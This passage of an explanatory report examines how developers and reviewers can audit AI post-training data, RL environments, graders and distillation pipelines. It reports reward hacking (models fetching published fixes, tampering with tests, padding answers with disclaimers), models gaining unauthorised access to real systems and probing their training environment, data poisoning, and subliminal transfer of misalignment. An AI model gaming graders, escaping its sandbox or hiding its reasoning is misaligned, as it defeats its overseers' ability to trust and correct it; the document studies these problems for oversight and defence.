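Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the bad examples before the defender inspects the data. That advantage depends on the defender being able to find those examples, and a sample of 1,000 that contains none of them helps very little. An attacker also needs access to the data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but add that researchers have studied this route less than the public web.

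Rare examples can matter even when no attacker planted them, as LIMA's 30 added dialogues did. A random sample of 1,000 examples from a set of 10 million would almost certainly miss a group of 30, whether or not they were well written.

### Sampling some parts more heavily

A reviewer who knows which parts of a dataset are riskier can read more of those parts, as bank examiners routinely do. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for its examiners, gives an invented example in which a bank may have kept counting interest from 100 doubtful business loans after it should have stopped. The examiners check all four loans in the two groups with the worst warning signs, and ten from each of the other two groups, which contain 50 and 46 loans. They find that the bank treated all four of the riskiest loans wrongly, along with one of the ten from the group of 50.

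The examiners found five errors efficiently, by checking only 24 loans. But that 21% error rate would be a poor estimate for all 100 loans, because the examiners chose loans they thought were more likely to have errors. The OCC calls this judgmental sampling and forbids examiners from using it to estimate an overall rate.

Drawing at random within each group and weighting each result by the group's size would remove the problem. This is called stratified sampling, and the groups are called strata. If the examiners had drawn both sets of ten loans at random, their estimate would be all four of the riskiest loans, five of the 50 (a tenth) and none of the 46, or nine in total. That figure would be rough, because ten loans is a small sample.

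The gain can be large for a small part of a large dataset. Suppose 1.5% of the 10 million examples, or 150,000, are about safety, the same share as in the Nemotron sets that NVIDIA has counted. A plain random sample of 1,000 would include about 15 of them, and if all 15 were good, up to 18% of the safety examples, or about 27,000, could still be bad. If a reviewer instead drew 500 from the safety examples and 500 from everything else, and all 1,000 were good, up to 900 safety examples could still be bad. The result for the rest would be weaker, with the number that could still be bad rising from about 30,000 to about 59,000.

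Stratifying also makes a search for 250 bad examples practical if they are all among the 150,000. The reviewer would then need to read about 1,800 examples instead of 120,000.

That proviso depends on the labels. Mislabelled examples do limited damage if the reviewer samples every stratum at random, because each example still has some chance of selection and the overall estimate remains sound. But they weaken any claim about a particular subject, so finding that the examples labelled "safety" are clean doesn't imply that the model's training on safety is clean. If the reviewer skips a stratum because its label sounds harmless, nothing in it can be selected, and an attacker who can guess which labels reviewers skip would know where to put bad examples.

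Accurate labels can also be unhelpful, because they usually record a subject or a source, while the reviewer may care about conduct. For example, NVIDIA's data on fixing software faults contains records of AI agents at work. NVIDIA found that many of the raw records showed habits it didn't want its model to learn, even though the agent had finished the task. Some agents had changed code without running any tests, and others had left debugging code in the finished product. NVIDIA used fixed rules to filter out such records. A reviewer who read only the safety examples would miss this kind of conduct, such as whether an agent checks its work before calling it finished.

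Reviewers can also choose examples by score, which produces a judgmental sample. NVIDIA, for example, hand-checked its best- and worst-scoring translations. This was a sensible way to find out whether the filter was removing broken translations, but it can't give the error rate among translations with scores in between.

### Questions that a modest sample can answer

A sample of a few hundred to a thousand examples works well for finding anything common, and the size of the dataset hardly matters. A fault that affects one example in a hundred has a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 300, whether the dataset holds 30,000 examples or 30 million. A reader would soon learn whether the answers flatter the user, hedge too much or run too long, and which mistakes recur.

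Sampling also works well for measuring the mix of subjects. OpenAI's labelers tagged many of InstructGPT's prompts by type, and among the training prompts used for rankings, 26.3% set an explicit constraint on the answer that had nothing to do with safety. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would estimate that share to within about three percentage points. But only 0.4% contained an explicit safety constraint. The same sample would contain four of those on average, and finding four is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.1% to 1%.

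A modest sample can even help a reviewer find gaps in the data, such as InstructGPT's suspected shortage of prompts with false premises. If a reviewer looked for such prompts in a random sample of 1,000 and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, that these prompts make up less than 0.3% of the whole set. The reviewer could then ask the developer whether that was enough. But the reviewer has to think of false premises before starting to read.

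## What is there to review in reinforcement learning?

A reviewer can draw a random sample only from data that already exists, and in RL the model writes most of the text it learns from during training. Before a run, the developer has RL environments (tasks, each with the software in which the model will work on it) and the graders that will score the results. The model's attempts, which researchers call rollouts, come later and change as the model changes.

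### One problem's way through training

Microsoft AI describes the training of MAI-Thinking-1 in enough detail to follow a single task. Suppose the training software draws a mathematics problem, whose file holds a question and a reference answer but no worked solution. The model makes 16 rollouts, each with a chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) and a final answer. A grader then compares each answer with the reference. The grader may be SymPy, a program that can check whether two formulas are equivalent, or a second language model. For competitive programming, the grader runs the model's code against the test cases that come with each problem.

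If the model solves some of the 16 but not nearly all, it goes on to a full set of 128. (One part of Microsoft's account includes the first 16 in the 128 and another adds them on top, so the total is either 128 or 144.) Each rollout then gets a reward:

$$R(q,y)=R_{\text{task}}(q,y)+w_{\text{lang}}\,R_{\text{lang}}(y)-w_{\text{len}}\,R_{\text{len}}(y)$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $y$ is the rollout, and the two $w$'s are weights that the team chose.

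The task term records whether the model solved the problem. On a mathematics problem, it might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The language term, which has a weight of 0.5, rewards the model for reasoning in English. It starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for every non-English word in the chain of thought, so it reaches zero at 200 such words. The team added it because the model had begun to mix languages as its reasoning grew longer, and the mixing coincided with numerical mismatches that destabilised training.

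The length term penalizes long rollouts. It multiplies the rollout's length, as a fraction of the maximum allowed, by the share of rollouts that solved the problem. The penalty for long reasoning is therefore larger on easy problems, where Microsoft wanted less looping and hedging. The term had a weight of 0.25 until the last stage of the run, when the team removed it.

A reviewer can check this formula by hand. The software drops any problem that more than 80% of rollouts solve, so the length penalty is at most $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$ points, and good English adds at most 0.5. A right answer therefore scores at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.5, so no wrong answer can outscore a right one by being short and in good English.

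The algorithm, a version of one called GRPO, then compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

$A_i$ is the "advantage" of rollout $i$. If 32 of the 128 answers are right, and we ignore the two smaller terms, a right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely, and it limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

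Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model reached the right answer by sound reasoning with one lucky guess in the middle, training strengthens the guess along with the reasoning. When the model works as an agent over many steps, a needless or careless step gets as much credit as the step that solved the task, as long as the final result passes.

Every five updates, the software copies the new parameters to the machines that generate text, so the next rollouts come from a slightly different model. It discards any rollout from a version more than 40 updates (eight refreshes) old. The rollouts for update 2,000 therefore can't exist before about update 1,960, and nobody could review them before the run.

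### How much text a run produces

Each update of MAI-Thinking-1 used up to 12,000 rollouts, and Microsoft's RL runs lasted thousands of updates. A thousand updates could use up to 12 million rollouts. The team reports that a run typically yields far more than a million successful rollouts. In its largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips only generated text, and the other 768 updated the model.

A single rollout can be long as well. The team began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and repeatedly doubled it to 128,000, or about 96,000 words. A rollout of that length would take nearly seven hours to read at the average speed for ordinary prose. Most rollouts are much shorter, but the longest tend to come from the hardest problems, where a reviewer might most want to know how the model got its answer.

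Some of this text ends up in a finished file. When a run collapsed, or when a better pretrained model became available, the team collected about a million successful rollouts and used them as SFT examples, so that the new model could start where the old one had left off. The team could filter out rollouts that showed reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the task's author did not intend. A reviewer could sample such a file before the next model trained on it, but the model that wrote the rollouts would already have learned from them.

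### What a reviewer can open

Five things are available for review, four of them before training starts:

| Object | Before the run? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | Yes | Unclear instructions, unsuitable subjects, missing kinds of task |
| Environment code | Yes | Shortcuts that the task's author left open |
| Grader | Yes | What earns reward and what costs it |
| Sampling rule | Yes, but not which tasks it will select | Which tasks can affect the model |
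| Stored rollouts | No | What the model did to earn its rewards |

Task text is the closest to an ordinary dataset, and reviewers can sample it in the same way. Microsoft found that many of its software tasks had short, vague descriptions, some little more than "fix things", while the hidden tests required something specific. A model given such a task has to guess what will pass. A human reader could spot this fault in a few minutes. Microsoft used an AI agent to rate each task for clarity, test quality, risk of giving away the solution, and feasibility, and to rewrite the descriptions of weak tasks.

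Task text can also show whether a developer considered a particular kind of case. Microsoft's honesty tasks include questions with false premises, which Ouyang and colleagues suspected were too rare in InstructGPT's training data. A reviewer can count these questions without knowing how the model will answer them.

How much environment code there is to read depends on the type of task. Microsoft generated about 130,000 tool-use tasks, such as booking travel or managing stock, but they share only about 150 environments, each with its own simulated database and tools. That is nearly 900 tasks per environment on average, and a small team could plausibly inspect all 150. Microsoft's 265,617 software tasks come from 94,044 different code repositories, or fewer than three tasks per repository. Reviewers can read the code these tasks share, but they would have to sample the repositories.

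Graders are the part of reinforcement learning that a reviewer can examine with something like a bank's conceptual soundness review. For example, Microsoft's reward for factual questions uses an AI judge that compares each answer with a reference and sorts it by whether it is right and how confident it sounds. Confident wrong answers lose the most, and declining to answer has a neutral effect. Confident right answers earn the most, and hedged right answers earn less because the team wanted to discourage excessive hedging.

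The size of the penalty for wrong answers matters a great deal. Suppose that a confident right answer earns 1 point, a confident wrong answer costs $w$ points, and declining earns nothing. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering confidently earns on average

$$p-w(1-p)$$

which is more than zero when

$$p>\frac{w}{1+w}$$

Ignoring hedged answers, a confident answer has a positive expected reward when the model is more than 50% likely to be right if the penalty $w$ is 1, and more than 80% likely if it is 4. So whoever sets $w$ decides how sure an assistant should be before it states something as a fact. A reviewer can question that choice without seeing any rollouts.

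Some graders are harder to read than others. A rule that counts words or runs tests is ordinary code. An AI judge follows a written rubric, which a reviewer can read, but a language model interprets it. A reward model is a learned network with no written instructions, so a reviewer has to examine the human preferences it learned from, as with InstructGPT. Microsoft uses all three for helpfulness and safety, and found that fixed rules were less prone to reward hacking. It also found that AI judges that rated style as 0, 1 or 2 worked better than judges with finer scales and were harder for the model to exploit.

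### Faults that appear when a model finds them

A model makes thousands of attempts during training, and some may do things the grader's author did not anticipate. Some faults in a grader can be found beforehand. For each software task, Microsoft checks that the tests fail on the unchanged code and pass with the fix that the project's own programmers wrote. It runs both checks several times and discards tasks whose results vary. This stage removed nearly two thirds of the tasks that reached it, though some failed because the training machines had tighter time limits or no network access, not because of a bad test.

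Those two checks cover only two possible answers, doing nothing and copying the original fix. They can't show whether an answer nobody thought of would also pass.

Microsoft has a language model monitor rollouts for such answers, and people review the rollouts it flags. In the software tasks, this turned up three main kinds of reward hacking. Because the tasks come from public projects, the model being trained could search the internet for the published fix. It could also find the fix in the repository's local history, which included later changes, or tamper with the tests. Microsoft cut network access to the minimum, deleted any history after the task's starting point, hid the new tests until grading, and restored any test files the model had edited.

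SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of the same kind, also had the history loophole until its maintainers fixed it. A reviewer who knew how repositories store old versions could have found it by reading the environment. Tampering is harder to rule out by reading. Microsoft says that a model can still alter the testing framework while it runs, or change what the program treats as equal, so its team keeps monitoring rollouts and adding defences.

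The rule that selects problems by difficulty can make a bad task worse. A task may be impossible to solve honestly because its tests check for something the description never mentions. At first every rollout fails, and the software drops the task as too hard. If the model later learns to exploit the grader and 13 of 128 rollouts succeed, the success rate is just over the 10% minimum for training, so the task now counts as suitably difficult. Because success is rare, each of those 13 rollouts has an advantage of about +3, six times that of a right answer on a problem that 80% of rollouts solve.

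This example is invented, but it follows from the published thresholds. A reviewer with access to stored rollouts could look for tasks whose success rate rises suddenly from near zero. Some of these rises will be real progress, and the reviewer should usually be able to tell which by reading a few of the successful rollouts.

Stored rollouts can also show that a grader is measuring the wrong thing. Microsoft compared its reward model's scores with a separate judgment of whether each response broke its safety policy. Of the responses that broke the policy, 87.8% still scored 3 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5. The reward model had learned what people liked, and people can like a well-written answer to a request that the assistant should have refused. Microsoft then gave any response that failed the safety check the minimum reward, whatever its other scores. A reviewer could not have found the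 87.8% figure by reading the reward model's parameters, and would have found at most a hint of the problem in the preferences it was trained on.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview, the company discovered that the model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their prompts, but the model wrote the notes on tasks that did not. It also kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling up disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model, and changed the environments.

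Someone who read the honesty grader carefully might have predicted the disclaimers, since InstructGPT probably learned to hedge in much the same way. The notes to an imaginary reviewer would have been much harder to predict, because each environment that mentioned a reviewer may have looked reasonable. The problem arose when the model carried the habit over to other tasks.

### How often are tasks faulty?

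Few figures have been published on faulty training environments, so benchmarks offer the nearest comparison. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software fault to repair and grades the repair by running tests, much as Microsoft's training tasks do. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that the benchmark had flawed tests and had leaked into training data. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

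These are test problems, not training data. OpenAI chose them because models kept failing them, so 59.4% is far too high as an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 138 audited problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so it has 500 problems in total. The flawed ones, about 82, are 16% of that total. This is a minimum because it assumes that every problem outside the audit was sound.

For training, the audit is informative only about tests that reject correct solutions, which penalise good work and push the model towards guessing what the test's author had in mind. Tests that accept wrong solutions reward bad work, which is probably more dangerous. Models tend to pass problems with such tests, so a search among frequent failures would mostly miss them.

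A training set could have a lower or higher rate of faults than a benchmark. Microsoft's difficulty filter drops any problem whose tests reject nearly everything, which would remove some of the flaws OpenAI found. But a developer can examine each of 500 benchmark problems far more closely than each of 265,617 training tasks.

Anthropic reported that during a review in spring 2026 it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training mix, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. This self-reported figure combines serious faults with what may be trivial ones. Still, at that rate, a reviewer who opened 30 environments at random and recognised every fault would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

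### How laboratories review environments now

Anthropic carried out that review because it had fallen behind in vetting its environments. It had noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack rewards, and had been building monitoring tools since then. These grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during a run. By spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than this system could vet them. People had to rule on each flagged environment, and a backlog formed.

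In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It wrote a specification that every environment and reward must now meet, rebuilt the review process, and had the environments' owners test and repair their work. Flagged environments returned only after they were fixed, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

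The rebuilt process still missed flaws. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Other flaws never triggered a warning. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss. That should reduce mistaken dismissals, but it also means more work for reviewers who were already struggling to keep up.

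Another reason for the freeze was that Anthropic had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of runs, an error that reading the task texts would not have revealed. Developers try to avoid this because a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave things out while behaving no better. Anthropic traced the error to several mistakes in how it had configured its environment software. A reviewer should therefore check directly in the code whether a grader can see the model's reasoning.

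Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments again in the summer, this time for several weeks, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the training environment, and adapted it so that the model would have no incentive to learn to evade it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents, partly because experimental training on 80 hackable environments led to much wider misconduct in simulations. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed efforts to repair or remove such environments, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

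OpenAI set out its own approach on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The term "safety case" comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and means an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI treats that standard as a goal.

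The guidelines combine machine and human review for environments and graders. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists dataset cleaning by AI agents, manual review and quality checks, and graders tuned to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. It adds that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. Taken literally, this rule would exclude Microsoft's language term, which counts foreign words in the chain of thought. Counting words seems far less likely to teach concealment than using a judge that reads the reasoning for signs of bad intent, but a reviewer would want the developer to have considered the difference.

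卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the same guidelines, mentions agents that repair faulty environments as well as find them. The guidelines also call for OpenAI to keep unalterable records of all its agents' activity in RL. Investigators could use these records to examine the rollouts after an incident. The records would also help routine reviewers, because a task can look harmless until someone reads what the model did with it.

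According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the safety cases were in use by 18 November, as was a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. To test it, Apollo will have access to relevant training data, intermediate versions of the models, and records of the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

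## Who or what writes post-training data now?

Models write the text in RL, and they now also write most of the SFT data before training begins. Labelers wrote the answers that InstructGPT learned to imitate in SFT. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, people wrote many of the questions, but models wrote nearly all of the answers in the SFT sets that NVIDIA describes. The main exception is hardware design, where the answers are circuit designs from public code repositories and two models wrote the matching specifications.

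The tractability argument assumes that someone chose the data. With machine-written data, a developer chooses a source of questions, a model to answer them and a filter for the answers, and may never see most of the resulting examples.

### From seed to training example

NVIDIA's data on fixing software bugs starts with reports of real bugs that programmers posted on GitHub. Several public datasets, including SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, had collected these reports. NVIDIA gave them to two outside models: MiniMax-M2.5, which reasons at length before it acts, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, which does not. The models worked inside four agent programs so that Ultra would not learn the conventions of only one.

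Each attempt left a record of every command and result, and a program accepted or rejected the record by fixed rules. Besides the untested changes and leftover debugging code mentioned earlier, the program looked for agents that never submitted a fix, kept cycling between editing and testing, or spent most of their turns reading files and rarely changed one. It also rejected any record containing one of nine commands for exchanging code with other repositories or searching a repository's history.

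NVIDIA describes no step at which a person read the records that passed. People chose the fault reports, the two models and the rules. A reviewer could read those rules in a few minutes and find something to dispute. For example, they cover how the agent worked but not whether it described its work truthfully. An agent that ran the tests, saw one fail and reported success would break none of the listed rules.

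The safety data began with about 45,000 English examples that NVIDIA had built for Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model in the same family. NVIDIA matched each prompt to a policy for how the assistant should respond. A model then wrote a response under that policy, along with reasoning about the safety guidelines. For Ultra, NVIDIA added the machine translations described earlier, dropping any whose back-translation scored below 0.8 out of 1 for similarity to the original. Roughly 38,000 to 40,000 examples per language should have survived this filter, far more than NVIDIA kept.

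The only human review NVIDIA mentions is a hand check of the best- and worst-scoring translations, which tested the filter and not the safety advice. The filter compares each translation only with its English original, so a faithful translation of a bad answer scores well, and one fault in the English data could enter the final set up to seven times. The response policies are the most deliberate part of this dataset, and there are presumably far fewer of them than examples, so a reviewer would do well to start with them.

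### The outside teachers

Researchers call it distillation when one model trains on the outputs or token probabilities of another, and they call the second model the teacher. NVIDIA names at least eleven outside teachers, from five companies:

| Data | Outside models that wrote it |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and proofs | DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
| Competitive programming | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |
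| Software faults | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| Command-line sessions | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Search and research | MiniMax 2.1 and 2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, gpt-oss-120b |
| Chat | Z.ai's GLM-5 |
| Graphics-chip programming and hardware design | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b |
| Translated mathematics, code and science | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| The STEM specialist's own SFT data | mainly DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

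In the chat data, GLM-5 wrote both the assistant's replies and all the user's messages after the first. NVIDIA took the opening messages from public collections of chatbot conversations. GLM-5 wrote several replies to each, and a reward model picked the best. GLM-5 then wrote the user's next message, following strategies that people had written, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. The user's objections in these later messages are therefore GLM-5's, though a reviewer may think they came from a sceptical person.

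NVIDIA chose GLM-5 deliberately, but whether GLM-5 gives in or holds firm under pressure depends on its own post-training data, which Z.ai assembled. A reviewer who asks why Ultra's chat examples read as they do will therefore soon need Z.ai's records.

Microsoft AI did not distill from other companies' models to train MAI-Thinking-1, reasoning that a model which imitates another is harder to steer and improve. Models still did much of the selecting and editing. To turn textbooks into RL problems, a language model marked where each question and answer began and ended, and matched them when the book printed answers separately. Other steps rewrote each multiple-choice question or proof three times as an open-ended problem, and dropped it if the three versions did not agree.

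Answer keys contain mistakes, so Microsoft AI also looked for problems on which its strongest solver rarely reached the book's answer. A judge model compared the book's answer with the solver's most common answer, presented in random order. If it chose the solver's, the pipeline dropped the problem. Although a person had written both the problem and the answer, a model judged whether the answer was reliable enough to train on.

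### From three steps to a branching pipeline

InstructGPT's training had three consecutive steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, went through two rounds of SFT, each followed by RL. The examples for the second round of SFT came mostly from the model produced by the first round of RL, so most of that data shows what an earlier version of the model had already learned to do.

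After SFT, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with RL on all subjects together, but there were so many environments that each subject got only a small share of every batch. NVIDIA therefore trained specialist teachers for subjects such as software engineering, search, office work and factual accuracy. It then combined their skills in one student model, using a method it calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

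In this method the student writes a rollout, and the teacher for that subject assesses every token in it. The advantage of a token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 10%. If the teacher would have given it 40%, the advantage is $\log 4$, or about +1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 1%, the advantage is about −2.3. The GRPO algorithm described earlier gives every token in a rollout the same score, so this is far more detailed feedback.

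NVIDIA ran the merge twice. In between, it trained several new teachers for the second merge, starting from the student model that the first merge produced.

A reviewer who received every file from the second merge would find prompts, text written by the student, and probabilities for each token. The files would contain no answers written by the teachers and no explanation of why a teacher preferred one token to another. Those reasons lie in the teachers' own training. The STEM teacher, for example, learned mostly from reasoning written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the student never saw that reasoning directly.

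The hidden data matters more in some subjects than in others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, the two merges closed only 17% of the gap between student and teacher. NVIDIA suspects that the student rarely produced the kind of reasoning its teacher had learned from DeepSeek's text, so the teacher had little to reinforce.

Conduct seems to transfer better. On a test of whether a model avoids inventing answers, Ultra scored 4.8 after SFT, 46.3 after RL and 78.7 after the merges. The last gain probably came from a teacher model that NVIDIA trained to abstain when unsure, adjusting the reward for abstaining during training. Someone who had studied only the main SFT data would have expected a much less honest model. A reviewer would need the history of that reward to judge whether the final model abstains too often or too rarely.

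NVIDIA doesn't name the model that wrote some of its training data for office work, calling it only "a strong model". This model wrote solutions to tasks from a company called AfterQuery, and the student trained briefly on them before the merge. With such a warm-up, the student's score on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, rose from 28.9 to 46.7. Without one, it reached only 35.3, so the warm-up accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain.

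MAI-Thinking-1's merge is easier to inspect because it leaves a file of text that a reviewer can sample. Microsoft AI combined its specialists by SFT, making four passes over text they had generated. A final, lighter round of RL then improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. A reviewer who saw only that last round would find graders for style and safety, plus a few STEM and coding problems included to maintain those skills, but would miss the training in which the specialists learned to reason and use tools.

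### Tracing the models behind a model

Open developers publish much of this history, but they scatter it across papers, web pages and code. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a system that pieces it together. The researchers, from Berkeley and Ai2, had first tried to do this by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still could not produce a reasonably complete list.

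ModSleuth begins with a release's official papers, dataset pages and training code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads them in batches and notes every model and dataset they mention. It then works out which names refer to the same thing. This is difficult because a paper may use the name "Olmo 3 32B" while the code specifies one particular version. If the sources don't settle which version is meant, ModSleuth keeps the vaguer name. Next, the agent reads the documents again and records each dependency with the passage that supports it. ModSleuth then repeats the process for the models and datasets it has found, so it can trace a dataset to the model that generated it, and that model to its own training data.

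A direct dependency is anything that affected the model's training, including a filter that decided which examples to keep. An indirect one influenced the developers' decisions without entering training, such as a benchmark that they used to choose between designs. Ordinary citations and comparisons don't count. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each claimed dependency against its source, and the researchers counted only those it could verify. They applied ModSleuth to four well-documented releases:

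| Release | Verified dependencies | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 613 | 5 steps |
| Olmo 3 | 305 | 8 steps |
| SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face | 98 | 3 steps |
| DR Tulu, a research assistant from Ai2 | 44 | 2 steps |

ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies in total, against 314 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose systems that Adhikesaven and colleagues tried. ModSleuth's advantage comes from the more complex releases. For DR Tulu, GPT-5.5 Pro found 46, two more than ModSleuth.

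A wider count, which includes dependencies that ModSleuth found while investigating related releases, comes to 1,654. Only 28 of these involve one model inheriting another's parameters. In 350, a model or dataset helped to generate, filter or otherwise process training data. For each of the four releases, at least three quarters of the dependencies came from outside the developer's organisation.

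DR Tulu shows how a source can become hard to find after only two steps. The main text of its paper attributes the training data to OpenAI models. An appendix mentions data from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system, and ScholarQA's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The default is good evidence that Claude was used, though someone could have changed the setting for that run. Adhikesaven and colleagues spoke to the developers of some of the models they traced, and in several cases the developers had not known about the dependencies.

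Olmo 3's developers used Qwen3-32B to generate responses for preference pairs, and also to judge RL tasks whose answers a program couldn't check. If Qwen3-32B has an odd preference, Olmo 3 could learn it from the pairs and then be rewarded for it during RL. A reviewer who looked at the two stages separately might not realise that the same model had shaped both.

The figure of 1,060 covers whole releases, including pretraining and evaluation, so it overstates the count for post-training alone. It also includes only what developers declared, so a secretive developer would appear to have few dependencies, and even an open one may have left some out. The counts don't measure influence, since a dataset that supplied 1% of the examples counts the same as one that supplied half. Adhikesaven and colleagues add that Claude both found and checked the dependencies, so the two steps may share blind spots.

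### Traits that a reader cannot see

Knowing which model wrote the data matters more if that model, the teacher, can pass on traits that do not show in its text. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, calling it "subliminal learning", and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A researcher tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and asks it to continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student model then trains only on those numbers, yet when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

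Besides preferences for pets, the original work tested whether misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, would pass from teacher to student, and it used code and chains of thought as well as numbers. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiments on open models because the OpenAI models that Cloud and colleagues had used could no longer be fine-tuned. They added preferences for actors and politicians, and had teachers generate chess moves. Their results support the original claims, but the strength of the effect varied between traits and tasks, and one model showed almost no effect.

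Reading the examples would not reveal the trait, because a list of numbers from a cat-obsessed teacher looks like any other list. The trait presumably makes some numbers slightly more likely, a pattern that would appear only across many examples. Even a reader who found the pattern could not connect it with cats, because the connection depends on the model's internals.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect using steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push it towards some behaviour. In this explanation, the student absorbs the teacher's vector for the trait from the data. This fits the finding that if adding a trait's vector to a running model has little effect, the trait doesn't pass to a student either.

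The teacher and student apparently need to start from the same base model. In the same paper, after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher, a Qwen student named cats as its favourite in 1.2% of answers, down from 2.0% before training. Its preferences for dogs and tigers also fell. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that researchers do not observe the effect when the two models have different origins.

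This condition should make hidden traits less of a concern for a developer that distils from other companies' models. DeepSeek and GLM don't share a base with Nemotron 3 Ultra, so their text is unlikely to pass hidden traits to it, though Nemotron can still learn whatever the text openly shows. But the condition does hold when a developer merges its own specialists. Microsoft AI trained three specialists from the same model, then fine-tuned that model on their text. Avoiding outside teachers made the company's data easier to trace, but it also meant that teachers and student shared a base, which is the main condition for subliminal learning.

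Suppose a specialist coding model has learned to cheat on tests. The developer could remove every record in which it cheats, train the merged model on the rest, and still pass on some of the tendency. Nobody has shown that this happens in a full-scale pipeline, which mixes text from several teachers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which measured how 30 traits affect one another, describes the effect as apparently brittle and leaves closed frontier models to future work. But it found that related traits tend to transfer together, so a test for one suspected trait could miss related traits that were passed on with it.

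The fine-tuning method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If so, developers who adjust all of a model's parameters would face less risk from it.

### Is machine-written data better documented?

A defender of the tractability argument could reply that machine-written data is easier to review in one respect, because the developer can keep the exact prompt, model version, settings and filter code used for each answer. When an InstructGPT labeler preferred one answer to another, the reason was usually lost. With machine-written data, a reviewer could also change one line of the prompt, run it again and compare the answers, which nobody could do with 40 contractors.

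Records of where training data came from have already proved useful. According to Adhikesaven and colleagues, Olmo 3's developers wanted to reuse a set of NVIDIA's reasoning examples, but without any that involved Meta's Llama models. The data identified which model had written each example, so they could select those from DeepSeek and Qwen. It would be much harder to remove one contractor's influence from a set of human answers if nobody had recorded who wrote each one.

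The reply holds only if the developer keeps the records and a reviewer can find them. The unnamed "strong model" behind Ultra's office work doesn't meet the first condition. ModSleuth's results suggest that finding records is difficult even for open releases. For 23.5% of the 9,112 links in its full map, the only evidence was in training code. The teacher also has to remain available for anyone to run the prompt again, and companies do withdraw models.

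Even a complete record may not explain the data. NVIDIA presumably never asked its software agents to skip tests or leave debugging code behind, yet many of them did. A reviewer who read only the instructions would have missed those habits, so reviewers also need a sample of the output. The reply is strongest for data like the safety data, where a written policy governs each response and a reader can compare the two.

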